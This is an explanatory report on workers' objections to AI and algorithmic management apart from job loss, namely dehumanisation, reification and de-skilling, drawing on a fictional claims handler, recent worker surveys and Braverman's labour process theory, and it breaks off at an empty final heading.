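# Worker objections to AI at work: dehumanisation, reification and de-skilling

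## What do workers object to, apart from losing their jobs?

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) both to do parts of people's work and to manage the people who do it. Workers, trade unions and scholars of labour object that AI will replace people, or already has, and that those people will struggle to find other work. They also object to its effects on the jobs that remain, and this report covers only those objections. Someone can keep their post, salary and pension and still say that the software has made the work worse, or made them worse at it, or that their employer now treats them as a component. Three of these objections recur, known as dehumanisation, reification and de-skilling.

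Safety researchers already distinguish job loss from other ways AI may harm workers. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) sorts 216 publications on AI and workers into 14 kinds of potential hazard. Job loss and labour market disruption form one category, covered by 120 publications. Dehumanisation (28), deterioration of skills (35) and inappropriate monitoring and management (60) are separate categories. These counts measure how much people have written about each hazard, which is a poor guide to how much harm workers have suffered, and only 7 of the 28 publications on dehumanisation rest on primary research. The first author also drew up the categories before the search began, so the review cannot show that the hazards occur separately in real workplaces.

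Workers seem to have several objections to AI besides the fear of losing their jobs. Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, sorted the criticisms of AI in its reviews. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports that fear of replacement was the largest group but made up only 20% of the criticisms. Resentment at compulsory tools accounted for 14%, and the use of AI for staff communications or surveillance for 10%.

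### An invented claims handler

Ruth, a fictional claims handler (a claims adjuster in the United States), works on home insurance claims. When a pipe bursts in someone's kitchen, she calls the policyholder, studies the photographs, and sends a surveyor if the damage looks older than the policyholder says. She then decides whether the insurer should pay and how much, and writes the decision letter. She closes about eight claims a day.

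Then her employer installs two programs. One processes each file and drafts a decision, a sum and a letter, which Ruth can approve, edit or pass to a senior colleague. The other picks her next claim, starts a four-minute timer, logs how often she edits the drafts, and turns the results into a score that her manager sees every Friday. Ruth and all her colleagues keep their jobs and their pay.

Insurance adjusters are unusually hostile to AI. According to Claims Journal (2026), 98% of their Glassdoor comments about it between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, against 53% across all jobs. These reviewers chose to post and to mention AI, so the figure does not mean that 98% of adjusters object. To separate objections about job loss from other objections, suppose an insurer guaranteed everyone's job and pay until retirement. One reviewer's complaint that "AI has replaced thousands of people"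 would lose most of its force, but the guarantee would not address another's complaint of often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors verify nothing.

Some complaints are about both the present job and the prospect of losing it. WIRED's *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026) found that adjusters worry they are training their replacements. If the insurer uses Ruth's corrections to improve the drafts, she has reason to resent making corrections even while her job is safe.

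### Tools that workers use, and software that employers use on workers

Of Ruth's two programs, the one that drafts decisions is an AI tool, which is software that a worker uses to do part of the job, such as drafting, coding or detecting lesions on a scan. The one with the timer is algorithmic management, which is software that an employer uses to assign, time, monitor, score or discipline workers.

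Algorithmic management is already common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 ways of using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Instructing includes allocating tasks, monitoring covers workers' speed, location, fatigue and tone in calls and emails, and evaluating includes setting targets and keeping a performance leaderboard. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used software in at least one of these ways, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The rates are this high partly because the definition is broad enough to include a firm that only uses software to schedule shifts.

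Much of this software contains no AI. Ruth's timer and score need little more than a clock and a database, so a complaint about "AI" in her office may be about simpler software that times and scores workers. The distinction also matters in law because, as the OECD points out, the European Union's AI Act covers only some algorithmic management tools.

An employer can also turn a tool into an instrument of management. Ruth's drafting program becomes one when her employer counts her edits. One adjuster on Glassdoor wrote that the company was "tracking and forcing individual AI usage". According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), some American employers go further and require staff to use a set number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) or log a set time on AI platforms.

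### Dehumanisation and reification

To dehumanise someone is to deny them human qualities. At work it usually means treating them as a machine or a replaceable part. Schulte and colleagues define it as "workers treated as work components rather than human beings". The objection is to how the employer regards and treats a person. Suppose a policyholder whose husband has just died breaks down on the phone, and Ruth stays on the line for twenty minutes. The timer runs out and her score falls. Nobody at the insurer asks why, and the software has no field where she could explain.

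Researchers use two narrower terms alongside this one. Objectification, the term used in most experiments, means valuing a person only for their usefulness to some goal. Organisational dehumanisation means an employee's belief that their employer treats them as a tool or a number, which researchers measure by questionnaire. This belief can be wrong. Ruth might hold it about an employer who cares about her, or never suspect a contemptuous employer who is polite to her.

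Reification, a philosophical term, means treating people, or relations between people, as if they were things with fixed, measurable properties. It is not a separate category among Schulte and colleagues' 14 hazards. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács made it a central criticism of capitalism in 1923, and *Digital Reification and the Future of Critical Thought* (Hudis, 2026) applies the idea to the current debate over AI.

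Suppose Ruth's score one Friday is 71. The number depends on her work, but also on the difficulty of that week's claims, the four minutes that somebody chose for the timer, and a rule that counts every edit as a delay. The score reflects a relation between Ruth, her employer and the claimants. Her manager reads it as a fact about Ruth, like her height, and after some months Ruth may too. The objection is to treating the score this way, not to counting itself. Before the software arrived, her manager also knew that she closed about eight claims a day, and could ask her about a slow week.

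A manager can reify without contempt. Ruth's might like her, remember her children's names, and still believe that she is a 71.

### Three things people call de-skilling

The third objection concerns skill, and the word covers three different events.

The first is de-skilling of the job, a change in how work is organised so that the job needs less skill, whoever holds it. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, mainly use the word this way, for cases where the work left to humans needs less skill than the original job did. Ruth's insurer could now give her job to someone with two weeks' training, although on the morning after the installation Ruth knows as much as she did the night before. Harry Braverman's 1974 work made this kind of de-skilling a central theme of labour process theory, the study of how employers control work and how workers respond. *Labor,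 Capital, and Machine* (2026) cites critics of Braverman who reply that new technology can create a demand for new skills even while it downgrades existing work.

Skill loss is a decline in what someone already trained can do unaided. After two years of approving drafts, Ruth may no longer notice that a water stain is older than the burst pipe. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accountants came to rely on highly automated software. When the company replaced it with a less automated system, the accountants could no longer carry out one of their accounting processes.

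The remaining event is a failure of skill formation, the process by which a beginner learns to do the work unaided. Tom joined Ruth's team after the software was introduced. He has never questioned a policyholder, so he has no skill at it to lose. Beginners can also fail to learn the work because nobody hires them. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* warns that hiring fewer juniors now could leave insurers short of experienced adjusters when a catastrophe or complex loss later requires them.

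A doctor and a labour sociologist can agree that AI de-skills people but mean different things by it. Doctors generally use "deskilling" to mean skill loss. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2025) reproduces an extract from a Lancet article by Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, which uses the word alongside "never-skilling", for a failure to reach competence, and "mis-skilling", for picking up the AI's errors or biases.

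Evidence for one objection is often weak evidence for another. Crowston and Bolici discuss a study of 5,179 customer service agents who received an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more issues per hour. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Crowston and Bolici interpret this as de-skilling, because a worker needs less skill to perform well. That is a reasonable description of the job, but it does not follow that any agent became worse at it.

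Skill loss is probably most worrying when the job still needs the skill. Ruth remains answerable for every draft she approves. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes the same position in medicine, where a clinician who keeps handing reasoning over to software may end up checking its results while gradually losing the ability to step in when it is wrong.

Automation may upskill workers rather than de-skill them, by removing the routine part of their jobs and leaving the demanding part. A spokesman for the insurer Lemonade told WIRED that automation lets staff keep their "empathy, care, and expertise" for the most complex claims.

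### How each objection can hold without the others

Ruth's insurer introduced everything at once, so the objections look like a single complaint. Changing one feature of her office at a time shows that they are distinct.

| Change to Ruth's office | Which objections still apply |
|---|---|
| The insurer scraps the timer and the score, and her manager talks cases over with her. The AI drafts stay. | The job needs less skill, and Ruth may lose hers. She has little reason to call her treatment dehumanising or reifying. |
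| The insurer scraps the AI drafts. Ruth investigates and decides again, and the weekly score stays. | Reification. The job needs all the skill it ever did. |
| The insurer scraps all the software. A new manager calls staff "heads" and replaces anyone who argues. | Dehumanisation, with no AI and no measurements. |
| The AI settles the simple claims alone. Ruth spends her days on floods and disputed fires. | Ruth's job needs more skill. Tom loses the easy claims on which he would have learned, so his skill formation suffers. |

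In the last case the Lemonade spokesman's argument is right about Ruth and does nothing for Tom.

In practice the three objections often reinforce one another. An employer who can train Ruth's replacement in two weeks has less reason to listen to her, and when a timer penalises her for investigating, she also loses the practice she needs to maintain her skill. Other complaints about the quality of work fit none of the three. The largest is work intensification, meaning more effort demanded in each hour, which 99 of the publications in Schulte and colleagues' review address. Fifteen approvals an hour would count as intensification if they tired Ruth more than an hour of investigating used to, which can't be determined from the number of approvals alone.

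### What workers do about it

Resistance affects what employers install. Among firms without algorithmic management, the OECD found, cost was the main reason for staying out, and staff resistance came second in every country surveyed except the United States. It takes several forms:

- Refusal: a worker declines to use the tool. Fortune (2026) reported a February poll in which many non-users said they preferred to work without AI, had ethical objections or worried about data privacy. Refusing alone is risky, and managers and workers who took part in workshops for *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) expected that open refusal would get a person replaced.
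- Workarounds: a worker appears to comply and does something else. Research that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites describes warehouse workers whose "work games" subvert the metrics. Surveys can overstate this sort of thing. In one that Fortune (2026) covered, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, but "sabotage" there included using AI tools that the company had not approved, which is hardly a rejection of AI.
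- Bargaining: a union negotiates terms of use. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts, established that nobody could require a writer to use AI.
- Lawsuits and legislation: workers ask a court to enforce the law as it stands, or ask a parliament to change it. Spain's Riders Law, for instance, entitles worker representatives to information about the rules behind algorithms that influence working conditions.
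- Quitting: Ruth finds an insurer that has no timer, if there is one. She escapes it, and whoever takes her chair inherits it.

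## How many workers share these objections, and which tasks do they want to keep?

Most surveys about AI at work ask whether people expect to lose their jobs. No large survey seems to have asked separately about dehumanisation, reification and de-skilling, so any estimate of how many workers hold these objections relies on questions written for other purposes. Researchers know more about which tasks workers would hand over to AI and which they would keep.

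### Tasks that workers would hand over

The most detailed source is WORKBank, a database that Shao, Zope and colleagues built for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Between January and May 2025, the Stanford team surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. Workers rated only tasks from their own occupation that they had done before. The team asked them to suppose that an AI could do the whole task and to rate how much they wanted it to, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Just before this, workers said how much they would worry about being replaced and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside.

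The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. This is a share of tasks, not of workers. Workers did not necessarily resist the other 53.9%, because a 3 meant "moderately", so a task could average 3 or slightly less even though the people who do it would be fairly glad to be rid of it. Only 6.2% of tasks averaged 2 or below, and 7.1% averaged 4 or above.

| Task | Average wish for AI to do it (1 to 5) |
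|---|---|
| Tax preparers: scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Emergency call handlers: maintaining files such as staff rosters | 4.67 |
| Payroll clerks: adjusting pay to correct earlier errors | 4.60 |
| Graphic designers: creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Editors: writing stories, articles and newsletters | 1.60 |
| Ticket agents: tracing customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

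Editors and graphic designers account for eight of the 20 tasks that workers least wanted to give up. Across arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that sector wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow, but "No content creation." Workers also want to keep some tasks that aren't creative. Ticket agents want to keep tracing lost bags, and logistics analysts want to keep contacting potential suppliers. Both tasks involve dealing with other people.

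These rankings are rough. Each worker rated about four tasks, which gives seven or eight ratings per task. In Shao and colleagues' statistical model, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings. Two people with the same job often disagree about the same task, so any list of what "workers" want to keep will misdescribe many of them.

Workers who answered 3 or more then picked their reasons from a list. The most common was freeing up time for higher-value work (69.4%), followed by the task being repetitive and the hope of better quality (46.6% each), and then stress (25.5%). Workers who answered 1 or 2 got no such list. The evidence on why people resist comes instead from spoken answers to a general question, "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?", which a language model sorted by topic. In those answers, 28% of participants said something negative.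 Of that group:

- 45.0% did not trust AI to be accurate, capable or reliable.
- 23.0% feared that it would replace them.
- 16.3% said that it lacks human qualities. Some of them worried about losing the "human touch", creative control or their say in decisions.

The last group is only about 5% of all participants. The participants weren't asked about this objection directly, so the share who would agree with it is probably higher. Distrust is the complaint most likely to be out of date, because AI systems are far more reliable than they were in early 2025. Better reliability doesn't address the objection of workers who want to keep creative control.

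Workers' reluctance to automate a task seems to depend at least as much on how much they enjoy it as on fear of losing their job. In the ratings, workers were less keen to automate a task the more they enjoyed it (a correlation of −0.28) and the more they feared for their job (−0.22), though both correlations are weak and may overlap.

Shao and colleagues also compared workers' answers with those of 52 AI experts, and found that for 47.5% of tasks workers preferred more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. However, the question was how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, so a worker could think a task needs a human and still want to be rid of it.

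### Whether AI is taking the enjoyable tasks

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI may take the tasks workers enjoy, even if they want it to take the dull ones. The researchers asked 202 American workers to rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions about meaning, such as whether the task calls for new ideas, leaves freedom over how to do it, or helps to build relationships. To extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, they then prompted GPT-4o, a language model, to answer as a worker in each occupation would.

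Next they compared tasks with high and low "exposure" to AI, which they estimated from patents. A task is exposed if AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up. The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. An art director's first layout is a more exposed task, and a counsellor's conversation with a troubled student is a less exposed one.

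The result depends heavily on simulated workers. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained, but the difference in creativity did not. The differences may also be small, since the researchers counted any difference of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The findings on happiness and freedom seem more reliable than the one on creativity.

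Ranjit and colleagues conclude that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization", a loss of meaning and ownership in daily work, rather than mass unemployment. This is a forecast, because they measured what tasks mean to people, not how people felt after AI took those tasks over. It would come true only if employers gave the enjoyable tasks to AI and workers found less satisfaction in whatever replaced them. An art director who likes sketching, for example, might or might not like choosing among fifty sketches instead.

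Shao and colleagues' data give the forecast some indirect support. They found only a weak correlation (0.17) between how much workers wanted AI to do a task and how well experts thought it could. For 31.6% of tasks, experts rated AI as capable but workers did not much want it to do them. For another 12.6%, workers did not much want AI to do them and experts thought it could not yet do them well. The ratings date from early 2025, so AI can probably do some of this second group well by now.

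Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 developers about how AI systems should behave. Developers leaned towards strict systems, while workers wanted tolerant ones. The gap was widest in education and in community and social services, where exceptions are common. Ruth faces the same problem, because her software has no field for a policyholder whose husband has just died.

Measuring job satisfaction before and after AI arrives would give better evidence. A 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, appeared to do this, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research. The paper had reported that 82% of materials scientists at a large American company were less satisfied with their work after receiving an AI tool. Older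 articles still repeat this figure, but nobody should rely on it.

### Workers who expect to stay in charge

Many workers expect to keep or gain autonomy when AI is used in their jobs. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed eight information technology (IT) workers, eight restaurant and bar staff, and eight doctors. Seven of the IT workers and all eight restaurant and bar staff expected this. Four of the doctors expected to keep their autonomy, and the other four expected to lose some to an AI that made decisions for them.

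The service workers were the most optimistic about their social standing. All eight expected it to rise because people would know that they could work with AI. One looked forward to giving a robot the chores that you cannot always ask a colleague to do. Half of the doctors, however, expected less credit for their work. One said that doctors earn respect by remembering small details about patients that their colleagues miss, and an AI would send every doctor the same reminder. This resembles the complaint about de-skilling of the job, since the doctor's memory would be as good as before but would no longer count for much.

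The interviews took place between January and April 2024, long before publication, and few of the doctors or service workers had used AI in their jobs. The researchers asked people to imagine an AI of their own choice. Most pictured a helper that took orders, summarised meetings or fetched patients' histories, and only one mentioned software for recording attendance and hours. Few people would choose to imagine Ruth's timer. So the interviews are decent evidence that workers don't object to AI tools as such, but weak evidence of what they think about algorithmic management.

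People who already work with such systems report a more mixed experience. *From Tool to Agent* draws on interviews with 16 Americans who had used AI at work for at least three months. The doctors among them still made the final decision, but for the bankers, an automated system approved or refused loans and they had to explain its decisions to customers. The same paper cites workshops with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries, who expected generative AI to do menial work under human review but still worried about de-skilling and dehumanisation.

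### What the polls count

One question in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) distinguishes losing a job from having it get worse. From 11 to 16 June 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one. It recruits its panel by drawing addresses at random, which avoids the worst problems of opt-in surveys. The client, Groundwork Collaborative, is a progressive advocacy group, so the poll isn't strictly neutral, but Ipsos published the full wording. For this question, Ipsos asked the 1,309 respondents with jobs which statement came closest to their view of how AI would affect their own job.

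| Expected effect on the respondent's own job | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will improve it by helping with some tasks | 34% |
| AI will not affect it | 34% |
| AI will not replace it, but will make some tasks harder | 12% |
| AI will not replace it, but will make it less fulfilling or satisfying | 12% |
| AI will replace it | 6% |
| Skipped the question | 2% |

About a quarter of workers expected to keep their job but find it worse, four times the share who expected to lose it to AI. A larger group expected their job to improve. The 12% who expected a less fulfilling job are the closest estimate of how many workers share the objections in this report. The estimate is rough because respondents could choose only one statement, and none of the statements mentioned monitoring, scores or how managers treat people.

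Answers in the same poll depended heavily on the question. When Ipsos offered two statements about AI in the whole American economy, only 30% chose the one in which AI frees workers from repetitive tasks, while 67% chose the one in which it makes their experience worse by "eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". Part of the difference may be real, since people can expect their own job to fare better than other people's. But respondents had no middle option, and the negative statement combined two complaints, so anyone who chose it because of lost jobs also had to endorse the claim about greater pressure.

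Universities and independent research centres have no members to recruit, but their questions are often less useful here. The Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in the UK, including 1,215 workers. Among the workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, and 54% thought that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates. Respondents were also asked whether, over the next five years, AI would mainly replace workers, help them do their jobs better, create new jobs or have no significant impact. None of these options covered AI making a job worse, so Ruth, who has kept her job but likes it less, would have had to choose "don't know".

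Other surveys measure how workers feel about AI. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of workers were worried about the future use of AI at work and 36% were hopeful. Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* (2026) surveyed 2,900 full-time workers in the UK and found that 58% were optimistic about AI at work and 61% felt overwhelmed by its pace. At least 19% were therefore both, which makes it hard to sort workers into supporters and opponents.

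### Surveys by unions and campaigners

Unions ask more about how employers use AI on workers, but they also have an interest in the results. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, a 2026 press release from the largest federation of American unions, reports that more than 90% of working people favour job and privacy protections from AI. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample size as 1,588. The AFL-CIO was testing support for its own programme, and its president called the results "a mandate to deliver".

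Wanting a protection is different from objecting to AI, and few people would turn down a protection with no apparent downside. In the survey, 94% of respondents thought workers should know whether AI monitors them, and someone who loves their AI drafting tool could agree. The AFL-CIO presents this alongside the finding that only 7% of employed respondents say their employer has told them how or when AI monitors them, while 70% say it has not. Some of the 70% may work for employers that don't monitor them with AI and so have nothing to disclose.

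GMB's *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026) reports a poll by the British general union. The union questioned 5,294 workers in May and June 2026, according to The Gadget Man's *Half of Workers Fear AI Will Take Their Jobs* (2026). In the poll, 48% worried that AI would take their job, and 48% said that bosses were using AI to track them or their colleagues. Yet only 29% said that their employer had introduced AI at all. The tracking figure may cover only that 29%, which would make it about 14% of the whole sample. Or many workers may not think of tracking software when asked whether their employer has introduced AI.

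De-skilling appears by name in smaller and less representative surveys. GMB (2025) gave a City of London committee a summary of members' views that November, which lists de-skilling and the "devaluation of professional expertise" among recurring fears. Members worried that managers would assume AI could replace their judgement, and that staff would develop less skill in writing and critical thinking. The summary has no percentages. Organise (2025), a British campaigning platform for workers, also found complaints of de-skilling and lost professional judgement in two surveys of 2,000 people each, which it ran after noticing that more of its users were discussing AI at work. People who join a campaigning platform are more likely than most to have a grievance, so these surveys are more useful for identifying objections than for estimating how common they are.

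Workers' use of AI is a partial check on the objections they report to pollsters. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) summarises a Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees, which found that half now use AI in their job at least a few times a year. Among people who use AI at work at least a few times a month, 51% told Ipsos that this was mostly or entirely their own choice, and 14% that it was mostly or entirely their employer's requirement. Nearly all the rest described a mixture. Workers who choose to use an AI tool may still resent the timing that comes with it.

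Among workers who have AI tools available but don't use them, 46% prefer their current methods, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement*. Others see AI as a threat to skills they spent years developing, such as specialised research, and would rather rely on their own expertise.

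## Why might employers use technology to reduce the skill a job needs?

Skilled workers are expensive, and they are hard to direct because they know things about the job that their managers don't. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974), an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith and watched the trade decline, argued that employers reorganise work to cut labour costs and gain more control over workers. The evidence for the cost motive is much better than the evidence for the control motive.

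### Employers buy time, not finished work

A manufacturer who orders a ton of copper knows what will arrive, but one who hires a coppersmith for a day doesn't know how much work will get done. Following Marx, Braverman distinguished labour power, which is workers' capacity to work for an agreed period, from labour, the work they then do. Employers pay for labour power, and how much labour they get from it depends on the tools, the supervision and the worker's willingness. Braverman thought that people working for somebody else's profit had little reason to be willing.

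Early industrialists tried to avoid the problem by buying finished work instead. They sent out materials for people to make into goods at home, or paid subcontractors who hired their own help. Some subcontractors in British coal mines had as many as 150 men under them. This fixed the price of each piece, but materials disappeared, quality varied, and the employer couldn't change how anyone worked. Bringing people into a workshop let employers set the hours and watch for idleness. At first they didn't change how the crafts were done, and a weaver in the workshop wove much as she had at home.

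*Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* calls this stage the formal subsumption of labour under capital. The worker now answers to an employer, but the work is the same, so the employer can get more out of it only by lengthening the day or making people work harder. Real subsumption begins when the employer redesigns the work by dividing it up, introducing machinery or applying science to it. If Ruth, the claims handler, had once been self-employed and then joined the insurer's staff but handled claims exactly as before, that would have been formal subsumption. Introducing the drafting program is real subsumption, because it changes the work of handling a claim.

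### How managers take over what workers know

Braverman's main example of redesigned work is the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer. In the 1880s Taylor became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Works, where the machinists had agreed among themselves to produce about a third of what they could. Taylor understood why. If they produced more, the company would cut the rate for each piece, and they would work harder for much the same money. He needed about three years of fines, lay-offs and pay cuts to break the agreement. He concluded that the underlying problem was managers' ignorance. By his own estimate, his men's combined knowledge and skill was ten times his, so he had to take their word for how long a job should take.

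Braverman reduced Taylor's remedy to three steps:

1. Managers collect what the workers know and turn it into rules. Taylor spent 26 years on experiments in cutting metal, and ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests on twelve variables, such as the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool.
2. Managers do the planning themselves. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. In Taylor's words, "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop".
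3. Managers hand each task back with instructions that specify what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Taylor put his results into a special slide rule that gave the best settings for each cut, and the machinists had to follow it.

A shop run this way could employ men "of smaller calibre and attainments", as Taylor put it, who were cheaper.

Ruth's drafting program, like the slide rule, contains judgements that a skilled person used to make and leaves somebody else to apply them. If the insurer uses her corrections to improve the drafts, it is also carrying out the first of Taylor's steps, without needing an engineer to time her work with a stopwatch.

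Taylor's most famous story is weaker evidence of de-skilling. At the Bethlehem Steel Company he had a labourer, whom he called Schmidt, load 47.5 tons of pig iron a day instead of 12.5, walking and resting on command. Schmidt's pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day, so the labour cost of a ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9. But carrying iron had never taken much skill, and only about one man in eight could keep up the new pace. Schmidt lost control over his movements and worked far harder, so this is a case of control and work intensification. The figures also come from Taylor himself, who was promoting a system.

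### The Babbage principle

Employers would have a reason to divide up skilled work even if every worker did exactly as asked. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that dividing the work of making pins made people faster. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, pointed out in 1832 that employers save money even if nobody gets faster. If one person does the whole job, that person must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and the employer pays the skilled rate all day. If the job is divided, the employer pays that rate only for the hours that need the skill.

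Suppose a job takes eight hours. Two of those hours need a craftsman, who earns $40 an hour, and someone earning $15 an hour could do the other six.

- If the craftsman does everything, the job costs 8 × $40 = $320.
- If the employer divides it, the job costs (2 × $40) + (6 × $15) = $170.

The employer saves the $25 difference in hourly pay on each of the 6 routine hours, or $150 in total. Dividing the job saves money overall as long as the extra supervision, handovers and mistakes cost less than that.

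An employer with four such jobs a day used to need four craftsmen, but after dividing the work needs only one craftsman and three people paid $15. The remaining craftsman now spends the whole day on skilled work, so the craftsman's job needs more skill than it used to, while the other three jobs need much less. Braverman expected this sort of polarisation and did not claim that every job would lose skill. He thought that the Babbage principle eventually came to govern all work under capitalism, including office work.

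His examples suggest the savings could be large. Babbage calculated that making pins with craftsmen alone would more than double the labour cost, even if they worked at the same speed. An early American meatpacking line divided the butcher's trade into more than thirty specialties, paid at twenty rates from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The company used 50-cent men only for the most delicate knife work on the hide and for splitting the backbone, and it used 18-cent men wherever they could do the job.

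AI gives the employer two more options:

| Who does the eight hours of work | Wages per job | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| One craftsman | $320 | Everything |
| A craftsman and a cheaper worker | $170 | Everything, divided between them |
| AI does the six routine hours | $80 | Two hours of skilled work |
| AI does the two skilled hours | $90 | Six hours of routine work |

These figures leave out the price of the AI. The arrangements in the last two rows cost the employer almost the same but have opposite effects on the job. If AI does the routine work, the craftsman's job needs more skill, but the lower-paid workers lose their work and beginners lose the easy tasks on which they would have learned the trade. If AI does the skilled work, the craftsman loses the job, and somebody on $15 an hour does what is left. Only this last case is the de-skilling that Braverman described.

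Once an employer has divided the job, each skilled hour that AI takes over saves $40 and each routine hour saves $15. An employer whose AI could do either kind of work equally well at the same price would therefore start with the skilled hours. The main obstacle is that someone has to check the AI's work. If a craftsman spends an hour checking the AI's two hours of skilled work, wages rise from $90 to $130, and two hours of checking would eliminate the saving. The checker also still needs the craftsman's skill. Ruth's insurer can replace her with somebody who has had two weeks' training only if the AI's drafts are reliable enough, or if it is willing to accept the mistakes she would have caught.

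### A test on nineteenth-century factories

The best historical test concerns American manufacturing. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) used an 1899 government study that recorded, step by step, how workers made the same product, such as men's lace shoes, by hand and in a modern factory. They analysed 4,398 of the matches that the study's officials had made between hand operations and their factory equivalents, and used job titles to classify workers as more or less skilled. In an average operation, skilled workers accounted for 44% of the labour time by hand and 13% in the factory. In 30% of operations, less skilled workers had completely replaced skilled ones.

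The researchers then estimated how much of this loss of skill came from powered machinery, which in most cases meant steam. Simply comparing operations with and without power could mislead, because owners chose where to install the machines. So a team member who knew the history of technology, without looking at the study, sorted the verbs describing each operation by whether the activity could have been mechanised at the time, as cutting and sewing could but overseeing and finishing could not. Using this classification to isolate the effect of power, the researchers found that it made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to lose skill. Factories used power in 55% of operations, so power accounts for about 5.6 percentage points (10.1 × 0.553) of the 35.7% of operations that lost skill, or roughly 16% of those operations. Even this may be too high, because overseeing is hard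 to hand to a less skilled worker with or without an engine.

The division of labour seems to have mattered more. In hand production, the average worker performed 49% of the operations on a product, compared with only 9% in the factory. In a separate analysis, this difference accounted for about 45% of the de-skilling, though Atack and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it was the cause. Even among factory operations that used no power, less skilled workers had completely replaced skilled ones in a quarter of cases, which also suggests that the division of labour mattered.

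The study probably overstates how much skill manufacturing lost as a whole, because the officials deliberately picked the most modern factories. The data on hand production are also weak. For about three quarters of the products, the officials had to find people who had once made them by hand and rely on their accounts.

These results support Braverman's view that employers can de-skill a job by reorganising it, with or without a new machine. They are much weaker evidence of why employers did so. Atack and colleagues think better transport opened larger markets, which made it worthwhile to divide the work more finely. The typical factory made about 15 times as much of a product as the hand workshop, and an operation in the factory took, on average, 17% of the time it took by hand. An owner who could save that much time had good reason to reorganise, even if the workers were obedient and paid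 the same.

Steam engines could not take over the activities that depended most on judgement, and Atack and colleagues remark that the same was true of later automation until AI arrived. In the worked example, steam could do some of the six hours of routine work, and AI may be able to do the two hours that require judgement.

### Did craft workers have so much to lose?

Critics have often accused Braverman of idealising craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he answered this in his introduction. He wrote there that he had always been "a modernizer" and that his nostalgia was "for an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would understand and direct scientific production. He thought basing work on science was necessary to free people from hunger and want, but he objected to managers keeping the science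 for themselves.

This is a good answer to the charge that he disliked progress, but it doesn't settle whether his comparison was fair. A factory hand looks badly off beside a master craftsman, but most people were never master craftsmen. Even in the hand workshops of the 1899 study, less skilled workers supplied more than half the labour time in the average operation. The typical factory worker therefore probably lost less than the book implies.

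Skill also seems to have risen in the economy as a whole. Katz and Margo, in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that nineteenth-century American manufacturing "hollowed out", as the share of artisans fell while the shares of white-collar workers and of machine operatives and labourers grew. That is close to the polarisation Braverman described. But across the whole economy, between 1850 and the early twentieth century, the share of low-skill jobs fell, the share of middle-skill jobs held steady and the share of high-skill jobs grew. Skill kept rising for much of the twentieth century, and a new polarisation began only in the late 1980s.

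Braverman accepted that the average job contained more science than before, but he argued that managers and engineers had gained this knowledge while most workers understood less and less of the process around them. He also distrusted the usual measures of skill. Statisticians called machine operatives "semi-skilled" even though some had needed only a few days' training, and employers asked for high school diplomas as an easy way to filter applicants. He quoted a personnel director at the chemical company Monsanto, who said that most factory jobs needed only the reading and arithmetic of a twelve-year-old.

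Braverman's point about diplomas is persuasive, and it means that longer schooling is weak evidence of more demanding jobs. But it does little to weaken Katz and Margo's findings, because they counted occupations. Braverman could reply that many of their white-collar workers had dull, subdivided jobs, and some surely did. However, the evidence that factories de-skilled work also rests on job titles, so rejecting job titles as a measure of skill would undermine that evidence too.

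### Why employers often need skill and cooperation

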